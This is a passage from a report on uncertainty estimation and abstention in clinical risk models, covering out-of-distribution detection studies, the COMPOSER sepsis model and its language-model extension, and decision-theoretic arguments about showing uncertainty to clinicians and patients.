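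*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) is the largest comparison. It covers seven density methods and 17 detectors that work on top of an existing network, each tried on three types of network, and uses data from 54,826 eICU patients and 18,180 MIMIC-IV patients. The table shows detection AUROCs for an autoencoder, the best distance method and the highest predicted probability, which is the simplest measure of a plain network's confidence.

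| Unfamiliar patients | Autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance | Plain network's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV patients, model trained on eICU | 0.965 | 0.969 | 0.512 |
| eICU patients, model trained on MIMIC-IV | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.134 |
| Other units, model trained on heart unit patients | 0.794 | 0.740 | 0.660 |
| Aged 70 or under, model trained on over-70s (MIMIC-IV) | 0.568 | 0.554 | 0.524 |
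| One variable multiplied by 10 (MIMIC-IV) | 0.764 | 0.724 | 0.457 |
| One variable multiplied by 1,000 (MIMIC-IV) | 0.866 | 0.854 | 0.218 |

The autoencoder and the distance method detected patients from another database almost perfectly. The plain network trained on MIMIC-IV was more confident about the eICU patient in 87% of pairs. The transformer, a newer type of network, was less overconfident, but in a simple example it was still very confident about inputs far from its training data.

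No method could reliably tell younger patients from the over-70s. That may matter little, because a 65-year-old's record can look much like a 75-year-old's and the same estimate may suit both. Failing to detect values that are wrong by a factor of ten is more worrying. Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that records with such errors clearly differ from the originals, yet even good detectors ranked an altered record as more unusual than an original only about three times in four.

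*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2025) compared an ensemble with an SNGP on the same MIMIC-III mortality task. The two predicted deaths equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.85. The researchers then made artificial patients by replacing some or all of the entries in real records. When they used random numbers, the ensemble missed 1.6% of the altered patients and the SNGP missed less than 0.7%. When they used entries from other patients' records, so that each entry was plausible but the combination might not be, the ensemble missed 33.7% and the SNGP missed 22.3%.

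The researchers set the cut-off so that it also flagged 30% of ordinary patients. If 20 of the invented hospital's 1,000 discharges had mixed-up records, the SNGP would flag about 16 of them and 294 of the other 980 patients, so about one flagged patient in 20 would have a mixed-up record. The missed cases are also hard to interpret, because some artificial patients had only a few altered entries, and swapping one normal heart rate for another changes almost nothing. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how well their artificial patients represent real ones. They also suggest that the transformer in their SNGP did not fully preserve distances, which may have weakened the model.

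### Missing and wrong values

According to *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, an impossible combination of values in a real record is typically caused by a data entry error, not an illness. Much of what a low-confidence flag catches in a hospital would therefore be bad data. The tests above provide little evidence about missing values, the most common kind of bad data, because Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed every patient with a missing value in the variables they used.

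Missing values are hard to detect because most models fill them in. Ulmer and colleagues, for example, used the average value, which can make a patient seem more like the training patients than they are. Suppose the patient with the 18% estimate left hospital without a creatinine test, and the model assumed an average result. If the patient's kidneys were failing, the estimate might have been 28% with the test, above the 20% threshold for a follow-up call. A distance score calculated from the filled-in record would look normal.

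Developers can instead tell the model which values are missing. The model may then learn from doctors' habits, because doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about. Those habits differ between hospitals, so a model that relies on them can fail at a new hospital. Epic recommends a simpler fixed rule, which is to discard early sepsis scores for patients without a complete blood count.

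*SafeImpute* (He, Ai and colleagues, 2026) applies abstention to the missing value itself. It fills in a missing laboratory result, such as the HbA1c test used to monitor diabetes, from the patient's other visits and from visits by similar patients, then gives each filled-in value a risk score. The score is higher if the value changes a lot when the method randomly drops some of the links between visits, or if there were few links to begin with. A conformity test compares that score with the scores of past values that turned out to be badly wrong. The method releases only the values that pass, using a cut-off meant to keep the expected share of unacceptable errors among them below a level the user chooses. Values that fail stay missing, so the prediction model or the doctor still has to deal with the gap.

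### COMPOSER's three modules

COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model that can return "indeterminate", accounts for old and missing values and checks for unfamiliar patients. Shashikumar and colleagues built it from three modules that run every hour for each patient, using 40 variables such as vital signs, laboratory results and age.

The *input module* reduces the influence of old measurements. If nobody has repeated a test, the model carries the last result forward, and if there has never been a result it uses the average. It then multiplies each standardised value by a weight:

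weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α² × hours since measurement / 24)))

The model learns a separate α for each variable. With α at its starting value of 1, a new result has a weight of 1, a day-old result 0.54 and a two-day-old result 0.24. Zero is the average on the standardised scale, so the weighting moves older results towards the average. The developers designed the weights so that the model could account for a result's age without learning how often staff order tests. A small neural network then compresses the weighted values into a shorter list of numbers.

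The *conformal module* tests whether this list resembles earlier cases. It uses conformal prediction's comparison with past cases, but doesn't produce a set of possible outcomes. The developers chose two reference sets from the training data, one of hours before sepsis and one of hours without it. They set limits on how much data could be missing and how wrong the model's prediction could be for an hour to qualify, and they chose limits that favoured catching sepsis over avoiding false alarms. For each new hour, the module measures the similarity to every member of a set and calculates:

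p = share of the set's members that are at least as unusual as the new hour

It does this for each set separately. The hour is indeterminate only if p is 5% or less for both. Suppose each set has 1,000 members, and 30 members of the sepsis set and 20 of the other are at least as unusual as the new hour. Then p is 3% for the first set and 2% for the second, so the model gives no score. If the second number were 80, p would be 8% for that set, and the hour would resemble ordinary non-septic hours closely enough to get a score.

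The *sepsis predictor*, another small network, receives only the hours that pass, and estimates the risk of sepsis.

COMPOSER can reject more than 5% of hours even with a 5% cut-off. Its reference sets contain selected cases that are relatively complete and well predicted, so many ordinary hours look unusual beside them.

### COMPOSER on past records

Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on six groups of patients from emergency departments and intensive care units in San Diego and at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. They trained it only on San Diego data. Its AUROC was between 0.925 and 0.953 across the groups. This is higher than most of the sepsis figures earlier in the report, but the scoring was more lenient. It credited any alarm from 4 to 48 hours before sepsis and muted the model for six hours after each alarm.

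COMPOSER rejected about 20% of the hours of patients without sepsis and 8% of the hours leading up to sepsis. It rejected more in intensive care (25–28% and 12–14%, respectively) than in emergency departments (14–16% and 7–10%). Hours leading up to sepsis probably passed more often partly because the developers tuned the reference sets to accept them, and partly because staff take more measurements from sicker patients. The model typically rejected all of these hours for only about 1% of patients with sepsis.

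The developers compared COMPOSER with a baseline, an ordinary neural network that used the same variables. These are the results at Emory:

| | Baseline, intensive care | COMPOSER, intensive care | Baseline, emergency | COMPOSER, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per patient per hour | 0.296 | 0.043 | 0.172 | 0.038 |
| Positive predictive value | 23.0% | 24.3% | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| AUROC | 0.910 | 0.925 | 0.910 | 0.938 |

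In a 20-bed intensive care unit, the baseline would raise about six false alarms an hour and COMPOSER fewer than one. But the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that were correct, barely changed, which is odd if false alarms fell by 85% and the two models caught a similar share of cases. The baseline's intensive care figures are also inconsistent. About 3% of hours were septic, and the baseline's specificity was 67%, so it wrongly raised an alarm in a third of the other hours. Even if it had caught every septic hour, its positive predictive value would have been below 9%, not 23%. The measures probably count alarms in different ways, and the size of the improvement is uncertain.

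Shashikumar and colleagues credit the reduction in false alarms to the indeterminate label. However, the baseline lacked both COMPOSER's input module and its conformal module, so the comparison can't separate their effects. In intensive care, false alarms fell by about 0.25 per patient per hour, and COMPOSER rejected about a quarter of non-septic hours. Rejection alone could explain the fall only if almost every rejected hour would otherwise have produced a false alarm, so the other changes to the model probably account for much of it.

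COMPOSER's advantage over the Epic Sepsis Model, which San Diego was using at the time, also depended on the unit. In intensive care, COMPOSER raised 0.029 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.132 for Epic's model. In the emergency department, the rates were 0.047 and 0.050, and Epic's alarms were right more often (36% against 21%). But COMPOSER's alarms there came earlier, a median of 2.1 hours before staff ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's.

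The developers acknowledge that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by how much data is missing and by whether the withheld score is high or low, so that a case with a lot of missing data might prompt staff to order more tests. They also suggest that hospitals track their weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate cases, since a rise could show that the model needs retraining. The evaluation did not include either suggestion.

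### COMPOSER at the bedside

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studies what happened when San Diego switched the model on in its two emergency departments in December 2022. It compares 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before with 1,152 from the 145 days after. When the score was above the threshold, a nurse who opened the patient's chart saw an alert with the main reasons for it. The nurse could answer that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was under way, or that they would tell a doctor immediately.

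After the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model of earlier trends, adjusted for season, age, severity and other factors, predicted 11.4% without the alert. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to about 22 fewer deaths. Staff also completed the recommended set of early sepsis treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

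Nurses received few alerts, about 1.65 each per month, and closed only 5.9% without answering. In more than half of cases they chose to tell a doctor immediately, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. Boussina and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation for the lower mortality. But nurses were probably more likely to tell a doctor about patients who already looked ill, and those patients might have got antibiotics quickly anyway.

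The mortality result depends heavily on the predicted rate of 11.4%. The actual rate before the launch was 10.3%, so the unadjusted fall was 0.8 points. Both departments started using the alert, so there was no comparison group from the same months. One reason to adjust is that the months after the launch were mostly winter, when sepsis is deadlier. Recorded cases also rose from 7.2 a day to 7.9. These figures imply about 0.74 sepsis deaths a day before the launch and 0.75 after it. Winter could account for the extra cases, but so could the alert, by prompting the orders that turn a patient into a recorded case. Patients' severity at the onset of sepsis was similar in the two periods, which is evidence against a large influx of milder cases.

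The fall in mortality was significant at only one of the two hospitals, a "safety net" hospital that treats many people with little access to care elsewhere. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that patients at the other hospital, a specialist centre, may have had so many other illnesses that earlier treatment was not enough. They add that staff may have worked differently because they knew they were being observed. Boussina and colleagues did not examine patients without sepsis, who could have received unnecessary antibiotics.

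The article does not describe a message for indeterminate cases. The alert appeared only when a score exceeded the threshold, and an indeterminate hour has no score. A nurse therefore most likely saw nothing, just as for a patient with a low score. If so, an indeterminate result gave staff no cue to check the patient or order a missing test, and the only possible benefit of abstention was fewer false alarms.

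The study can't show whether abstention had that benefit. It offers some evidence that a well-run sepsis alert can help, but almost none that withholding scores does, because it compared months with an alert to months without one. The launch also brought six months of preparation, staff training, regular feedback and a new way for nurses to message doctors. To isolate the effect of abstention, the hospital would have had to compare COMPOSER with a version that scored every patient, and to know how many indeterminate patients had sepsis and how quickly staff treated them.

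### A language model for scores near the threshold

The San Diego team later added a language model to the system and called the extended version COMPOSER-LLM. It sends an alert for any score above 0.75 and none for scores below 0.5. For scores in between, the language model reads the patient's notes. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes the steps.

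The open-source language model Mixtral 8x7B searches the notes for signs such as fever, low blood pressure or a suspected bacterial infection. It answers each question three times, and the system uses the majority answer. A calculator then estimates how likely each of 19 conditions is by multiplying how common the condition is by how often each sign occurs in patients who have it. The system sends an alert if sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

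The developers tested the system on past emergency visits, then on 754 new ones in May and June 2024. Staff saw no alerts during the new visits. Both tests included only patients with at least one score above 0.5.

| | COMPOSER alone, past visits | With language model, past visits | COMPOSER alone, new visits | With language model, new visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
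| Positive predictive value | 22.6% | 52.9% | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient per hour | 0.037 | 0.0087 | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

Asking the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis worked much worse on past visits, with a sensitivity of 34.4% and a positive predictive value of 35.1%. The calculator therefore seems to matter as much as the notes. Doctors on the research team reviewed 50 false alarms and judged that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. *COMPOSER-LLM* argues that counting such alerts as useful raises the positive predictive value above 80%. An alert for a patient with an infection may well be useful, but the doctors knew they were reviewing their own system's alerts.

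The scoring rule favours the new system. For a patient with sepsis, an alert counted as correct if sepsis was among the five most likely conditions. For a patient without sepsis, it counted as false only if sepsis was the single most likely condition. If sepsis ranked third for a patient without it, the system could therefore raise an alert that the developers did not count as false. The improvement in positive predictive value is probably smaller than the table shows.

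The developers call scores between 0.5 and 0.75 "high-uncertainty" because alarms in that range were often false, not because the patients are unfamiliar to the model. The language model does not review indeterminate cases, so a patient whose record has too many gaps for COMPOSER to score would not reach it, even though the notes might contain the missing information. The developers limited the language model's use partly to save money, and it ran only about ten times a day.

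## Whether uncertainty about a risk should change the decision

A hospital that can compute an interval around the 18% patient's risk still has to decide whether to show it. Riley and colleagues recommend that models report the uncertainty of each estimate, which most do not. They cite the prediction researcher Michael Kattan among those who disagree. The main argument on that side comes from decision theory and concerns a choice between two actions, such as calling a patient after discharge or not calling:

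1. The doctor should take the action with the higher expected benefit.
2. The expected benefit of each action depends only on the patient's average risk.
3. So an interval around the average can't change which action is better.

### The threshold and net benefit

Let B be the average benefit of calling a patient who would otherwise come back, and H the cost of calling one who would have stayed well. For a patient with risk p, the expected gain from calling is:

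p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is positive when p is greater than the risk threshold, t = H / (B + H). Choosing a threshold therefore implies a judgement about how bad one mistake is relative to the other, because H / B = t / (1 − t). *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At a threshold of 2%, the ratio is 49 to 1.

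If benefits are measured in units that make B + H equal to 1, the expected gain from calling is p − t. For the 18% patient it is 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.02, so the hospital should not call. The five models put this patient's risk at 9%, 12%, 16%, 22% and 31%, which gives gains of −0.11, −0.08, −0.04, 0.02 and 0.11. These also average −0.02. The two results always match because the gain rises in a straight line with the risk, so the average gain depends only on the average risk, not on how widely the models' estimates are spread.

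Net benefit applies the same trade-off to a whole group of n patients:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Per 1,000 patients, the invented hospital's model catches 80 returning patients and prompts 170 unnecessary calls. Its net benefit is 0.080 − 0.170 × 0.25 = 0.0375, equivalent to catching 37.5 returning patients per 1,000 with no unnecessary calls. Calling nobody has a net benefit of 0, and calling everyone has a net benefit of −0.0625. Since people disagree about the threshold, *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains how to plot net benefit across a range of thresholds and look for the model that does best throughout.

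In the classical theory, expected net benefit alone determines whether to adopt a model, and uncertainty matters only in deciding whether to do more research. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson, 2022) sets out this position, which requires that the decision-maker be risk-neutral and that adopting the model involve no irrecoverable costs.

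### Where the premises are weak

In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010) point out that decision-makers routinely fail to maximise expected benefit, and propose an approach based on the regret that people expect to feel. But the premise is about how doctors should choose, so evidence that they choose differently doesn't refute it.

Aversion to risk is a better objection, though it applies more to hospitals than to patients. The 18% patient will either come back or not, and the chance is 18% whether the spread is narrow or wide. B already includes any strong fear of coming back, so the spread would matter only to a patient who dislikes unknown odds for their own sake. A hospital has more reason to care about the spread because an error in the model affects many patients at once. It also can't easily undo the work of building the model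 into its record software, one of the irreversible costs that Sadatsafavi and colleagues mention.

The second premise is that B and H are the same at every level of risk. If calls help patients at moderate risk but do little for those so ill that they will be readmitted anyway, the gain from calling is no longer a straight-line function of risk, and the spread of the risk estimate can change the decision even with two actions.

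It also matters how the average risk is calculated. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted regression equation puts his risk at 5.1%, so he should have the biopsy. They then refitted the model to many bootstrap samples and averaged his risk across the versions, which gave 4.7% (the median was 4.3%), so he should not have it. They consider 4.7% more accurate because it takes account of uncertainty in the model's weights. They expect such reversals mainly for people close to their threshold whose range of plausible risks is heavily skewed.

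The example gives developers a reason to compute uncertainty, but not a reason to show it to doctors, because a screen showing only "4.7%" would lead to the same decision. The correction is also debatable. It treats each bootstrap version as a possible truth, whereas a common older use of the bootstrap treats the gap between the original estimate and the versions' average as a sign of bias. That would move the estimate the other way, to 5.5%. Either way, the choice matters little for this man, because both actions have almost the same expected benefit when the risk is so close to the threshold.

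### A third action

Supporters of showing uncertainty usually have more than two actions in mind. Kompa and colleagues compare a model without uncertainty to a hurricane forecast that gives only the most likely point of landfall. Forecasters also publish a cone of other likely paths, which officials use to plan evacuations. For sepsis, Kompa and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients with confident high scores first, but also examine those with uncertain scores and order more laboratory tests for them. A comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarised in the University of Southampton's *Unlocking the clinical potential of AI* (2023), argues that successful clinical tools "must also convey uncertainty". It recommends conformal prediction to give clinicians a list of diagnoses to follow up. Such a list could help them choose the next test when there are many possible diagnoses, but for a yes-or-no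 outcome such as readmission, the method would give the same result for every patient with an 18% estimate.

Riley and colleagues give several reasons, including that patients may ask how sure the doctor is, and that large uncertainty for one group of patients can show that a model is unfair to them. The reason most relevant to a single decision is that uncertainty may prompt the doctor to get more information. The argument from expected benefit assumed that the doctor could only call or not call, so this does not contradict it. If the doctor can also investigate, the spread affects the expected benefit of investigating.

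Suppose two patients both have an average risk of 18%, and the threshold for calling a patient is 20%. The *narrow patient's* true risk is equally likely to be 16% or 20%. The *wide patient's* is equally likely to be 3% or 33%. Without more information, the hospital should call neither. Now suppose a nurse can review the case and find out the true risk.

For the narrow patient, the review is worth nothing. If the risk is 16%, the hospital still doesn't call, and if it is 20%, calling and not calling are equally good. For the wide patient, half of all reviews would find a risk of 33%, and the call would then gain 0.33 − 0.20 = 0.13. The other half would change nothing. The review is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.065 on average. In general, if Θ is the unknown risk and m its average:

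value of the review = E[max(Θ − t, 0)] − max(m − t, 0)

The table applies this formula at a 20% threshold to these two patients, the 18% patient with five estimates, and the three hard cases described earlier.

| Patient | Average risk | Estimate uncertainty, Var(Θ) | Share of estimates at or above 20% | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 18% | 0.0004 | 50% | 0 |
| Wide | 18% | 0.0225 | 50% | 0.065 |
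| Five estimates | 18% | 0.0061 | 40% | 0.026 |
| Rare | 50% | 0.0800 | 80% | 0.020 |
| Well-studied | 50% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Low-risk | 2% | 0.0009 | 0% | 0 |

Simple rules for placing a flag do badly here. A rule based on the largest spread would choose the rare patient, who has 13 times the variance of the 18% patient with five estimates but gains less from a review. The hospital should call the rare patient anyway, and most of the plausible risks support that decision. Riley and colleagues suggest looking at how much of the uncertainty falls on each side of the threshold, and treating a split such as 60% to 40% as possibly inconclusive. This rule would treat the narrow and wide patients the same, since both are split evenly. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* treats any interval that spans the threshold as ambiguous, regardless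 of how far it extends past the threshold. A good flag would depend on how much the hospital could lose by acting on the average.

The review also has to be quick. At a threshold of 20%, an unnecessary call loses 0.20 in these units, and the wide patient's review is worth about a third of that. If a call's only downside is 20 minutes of a nurse's time, the review must take less than about six and a half minutes. Reading the record properly could easily take longer. Reviews are easier to justify when the action is expensive or harmful, such as surgery.

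Real reviews do not reveal the true risk. If the nurse could tell 3% from 33% correctly only 80% of the time, the review would be worth 0.035, about half as much as one that did reveal it. If the nurse's accuracy were below about 57%, the review would be worth nothing, because the average risk among patients rated at 33% would still be under 20%.

New information can also be valuable for a patient with no estimate uncertainty. Suppose all the models put a patient's risk at 18%, and the nurse asks whether the patient lives alone. If the answer is equally likely to move the risk to 8% or 28%, asking is worth 0.04, more than the review for the patient with five estimates. A flag based on disagreement between models would miss this patient. It identifies patients for whom the model's estimate from the record may be wrong, but a bedside question may help other patients more.

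### The value of more data

Developers can make the same calculation for a whole model to find out whether they should collect data from more patients. Sadatsafavi and colleagues call the result the expected value of perfect information. They build many bootstrap versions of the model and treat each in turn as the truth. For each version, they calculate the net benefit of the proposed model's decisions and of the decisions someone who knew the truth would make. They then average over the versions and subtract the net benefit of the best available strategy, which may be the model, treating everyone or treating nobody, from the net benefit of deciding with the truth known.

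They tested this on 1,000 patients drawn at random from the GUSTO-1 heart attack trial, with more aggressive treatment for anyone whose risk of death within 30 days exceeded 2%. Treating everyone had an expected net benefit of 0.0478, compared with 0.0484 for the model and 0.0489 for the correct model. The model therefore gained 0.0006 over treating everyone, and the correct model would have gained 0.0011, which is 87% more when calculated from the unrounded figures. At this threshold, a gain of 0.0006 corresponds to about three fewer unnecessary treatments per 100 patients. With all 40,830 patients in the trial, the value of perfect information, meaning the expected gain from replacing the model with the correct one, fell below 0.00001.

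Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest that developers collect more data before moving on if the correct model would gain about twice as much as the current one. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025), by Sadatsafavi, Gustafson, Setayeshgar and colleagues, extends the approach to studies that test a finished model on new patients. Researchers usually choose the size of such a study to get narrow confidence intervals. They could instead choose a size that makes the study likely to identify the best strategy, or one that gives a large enough expected gain in net benefit. The paper's worked example is a model that predicts deterioration in patients in hospital with COVID-19.

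The model's decisions can still be wrong when this value is close to zero, because the calculation covers only uncertainty from a limited sample and assumes that the model's form is correct. It also ignores differences between the patients in the data and those the hospital will treat. It would therefore miss much of the variation that Barreñada and colleagues found in their ovarian tumour study. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson advise caution with machine learning models.

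### Telling patients

Whether to tell patients about uncertainty is partly a separate question, because patients may want to know about it even when it changes no decision. Riley and colleagues consulted patient groups, whose members generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. A member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a relative a "70% chance of survival". This person felt that knowing the interval around that figure might have changed the treatment and would have left the family better informed.

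Even so, Riley and colleagues do not recommend telling every patient about the uncertainty. Even a single risk estimate can be hard to explain, and adding an interval makes it harder. They also cite concerns that discussing uncertainty could cause anxiety or reduce trust, and guidance on decision aids that urges caution because patients may find uncertainty distressing and hard to understand.

Some evidence suggests that most people want to hear about uncertainty even though it worries them. Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, showed 111 members of the British public two videos of a consultation about headaches or a change in bowel habit. The doctor was open about being unsure of the diagnosis in one video and did not mention it in the other. An estimated 64% preferred the open version (95% confidence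 interval 55% to 73%), although it raised their worry by 1.14 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers found no clear difference in trust. The participants were not ill, and more than three quarters had a degree, so the results may not apply to a frightened patient on a ward.

*What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* (Recchia, Moser and Freeman, 2024) came closer to testing a low-confidence flag. In one experiment, 1,777 people in the United Kingdom imagined that they had kidney cancer and used an online prediction tool to choose between monitoring and surgery. Some saw a statement that the tool's estimates were "less well tested" for people like them. Others saw a more general statement of uncertainty or none at all. The statements had no detectable effect on trust, worry or whether people changed their treatment choice. This is reassuring about anxiety,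 but it also suggests that people may ignore a short warning.

*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* describes other trials, in Norway and the United States, that did find effects. Participants received information about whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. Showing a margin of error made them less likely to say they would wear glasses, and in Norway one version also made the information seem less trustworthy. By the expected-benefit argument, a margin of error should not change the choice if the average benefit stays the same. But people may reasonably take a wide margin as a sign that the estimated benefit is too high, and so expect a smaller benefit on average. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that stating statistical uncertainty may slightly reduce trust in a number but not necessarily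 in its source.

Some patients do not want the risk estimate at all, let alone an uncertainty interval. In *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis*, 25% preferred not to know their general life expectancy and 31% did not want to know their risk of dying within a year.

People also confuse the two kinds of uncertainty. In *Perspectives of people living with Parkinson's disease on personalized prediction models*, most participants said they would prefer the least uncertain prediction, by which they meant a very high or very low chance, since 50% was "a lottery". That is uncertainty about the outcome, whereas a low-confidence flag marks uncertainty about the estimate. A doctor who tells such a patient that an 18% estimate is unreliable may need to explain that the risk could be higher or lower, and what the hospital can do to find out.

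The member of the Ewing sarcoma group noted that the value of knowing how confident the doctors are can depend on the treatment options, and asked whether it matters if "there is only one treatment path available." This person thought the patient should decide.

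## Abstention and the patients it leaves to clinicians

When a model withholds an estimate, someone still has to decide whether to call the patient. The usual measures of abstention leave out that decision because they count only the patients the model scores. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) credits a 1970 paper by Chow on rejecting cases in pattern recognition, and later work, with formalising the trade-off between answering more often and making fewer errors.

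### Coverage and selective risk

A *selection rule* determines which patients get an estimate. Most rules compute a confidence score c(x) from the patient's record x and compare it with a cut-off τ. The model gives an estimate if c(x) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage(τ) = P(c(X) ≥ τ)

selective risk(τ) = P(error | c(X) ≥ τ)

Coverage is the share of patients who get an estimate. Selective risk is the error rate among those patients; "risk" here does not mean a patient's chance of readmission. In the invented hospital, an error is calling a patient who was not readmitted or not calling one who was. The model makes 170 + 70 = 240 errors on 1,000 patients, so its selective risk at full coverage is 24%.

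Suppose the hospital now withholds the estimates of the 200 least certain patients.

| | All 1,000 | 800 scored | 200 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came back, estimate 20% or above | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Came back, estimate below 20% | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Did not come back, estimate 20% or above | 170 | 100 | 70 |
| Did not come back, estimate below 20% | 680 | 610 | 70 |
| Error rate | 24% | 17.5% | 50% |

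When the model withholds predictions for the 20% of patients on whom its error rate is 50%, coverage falls to 80% and selective risk, the error rate among the remaining patients, falls to 17.5%. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the two groups' rates (0.8 × 17.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 24%), so withholding a group lowers selective risk only if the model is wrong about that group more often than about the rest.

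The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for every cut-off. We have two points on the invented hospital's curve, 24% at full coverage and 17.5% at 80%. Withholding 200 patients at random would leave selective risk at about 24%. A rule that knew every error in advance would withhold 200 of the 240 patients with wrong predictions, leaving 40 errors among the other 800 patients, or 5%. No real rule can come close to that, because many errors result from outcome uncertainty. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, measures how far a real curve lies from this ideal and splits the gap into five sources of error.

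### Why a better curve can go with worse care

Before abstention, 70 of the 150 returning patients got no call. With abstention, the model misses 40 of the returning patients it scores, and staff must decide whether to call the 60 whose scores are withheld. If staff call k of those 60, the hospital misses 100 − k in total, which is more than before unless staff call at least 30.

| What staff do with the 200 withheld patients | Total calls | Returning patients missed | Net benefit per 1,000 |
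|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model's estimates (no abstention) | 250 | 70 | 37.5 |
| Call none of them | 150 | 100 | 25 |
| Call 100 at random | 250 | 70 on average | 37.5 |
| Call all of them | 350 | 40 | 50 |

Selective risk is 17.5% in each of the last three rows, but the number of missed patients ranges from 40 to 100. Staff can easily match the model on these 200 patients, because its estimates for them are no better than chance. The danger is that staff make fewer calls, for example because they mistake a missing score for a low one.

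Calling all 200 patients works best because 30% of them come back, which is above the 20% threshold. A hospital should check this rate in its past records before deciding what happens by default when the model abstains. The 100 extra calls also need staff, and a hospital that set its threshold by capacity may not have enough.

A developer could also improve the curve in a way that makes the model useless. If the hospital withheld all 250 estimates of 20% or above, coverage would be 75% and selective risk would fall to 70 / 750, or 9.3%. The model would then score only patients whose estimates are too low to prompt a call. Selective risk improves because it counts an unnecessary call and a missed readmission equally, whereas a 20% threshold implies that a missed readmission is four times as bad.

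Abstention is easier to justify when staff have a better way to get the answer. Dong, Xu-Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous noninvasive blood gas estimation in critically ill pediatric patients*, built a model that estimates the acidity and carbon dioxide level of ventilated children's blood between blood tests. They set it to abstain on the most uncertain samples, about a quarter of the total. On later patients, this narrowed the range containing 95% of the carbon dioxide errors from ±9.7 to ±8.7 mmHg. When the model abstains, staff can draw blood and measure the true value, whereas no test can show whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days.

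### The sickest patients and false reassurance

In the invented hospital, 30% of the patients whose scores are withheld come back, compared with 11% of those the model scores. Flagged patients often have worse outcomes than the rest. When most estimates are low, those of sicker patients lie closer to 50%, where estimates have more room to vary. Severe illness is also less common, so the model has fewer similar patients to learn from. But the pattern depends on the rule for withholding scores. COMPOSER rejected a smaller share of the hours before sepsis than of other hours, partly because of how its developers tuned it.

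Wang and colleagues, who developed CURA for clinical notes, sorted patients by uncertainty and found that the share who died within seven days of discharge rose with uncertainty for every method, most clearly for CURA. They consider this desirable because the model could handle low-uncertainty patients and doctors could review the others. However, their uncertainty score only measures how close an estimate is to 50%, so for low estimates it ranks patients in the same order as their predicted risk. The result therefore shows that CURA ranks patients well but provides no separate evidence about which estimates are unreliable.

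They also report the area under the risk-coverage curve, for which lower is better. A model that predicts "no" for everyone is a useful comparison. Its error rate equals the event rate at every level of coverage, so its area also equals the event rate. This assumes that a prediction counts as an error when it falls on the wrong side of 50%, the threshold Wang and colleagues use for accuracy.

| Outcome | "No" for everyone | Baseline model | CURA |
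|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Death in hospital | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Intensive care for over a day | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

CURA is much better than the baseline at predicting death after discharge. For long intensive care stays, both do worse than predicting "no" for everyone.

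*False reassurance* is the opposite danger, in which the model confidently scores a patient as low-risk and is wrong. In the invented hospital, 40 patients whom the model scores below 20% are readmitted. They get neither a call nor a flag, and they make up 27% of all readmissions. Abstention can't help them, and it may harm them if it leads staff to trust the remaining scores more.

Wang and colleagues define the false reassurance rate as the share of patients with the event whose risk estimate and uncertainty score are both below 0.1. CURA had the lowest rate for four of the five outcomes, and Monte Carlo dropout had a slightly lower rate for death in hospital. Cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.15 gave similar results.

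The rate can improve even if the model gets no better at identifying who is at risk. An uncertainty score below 0.1 requires an estimate below about 1.3% or above 98.7%, so the rate is the share of patients with the event whose estimate was below 1.3%. A model that gave everyone a 5% risk would have a perfect rate of zero. CURA's training moved many estimates away from zero, which alone would lower the rate.

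Another of their tests avoids this problem by having each model handle the same fraction of patients, those with the lowest uncertainty, and counting the deaths it missed among them. CURA missed fewer over most of the range of fractions. This is the better evidence that CURA reduces false reassurance, but it comes from past records at one hospital, and no clinician used the scores.

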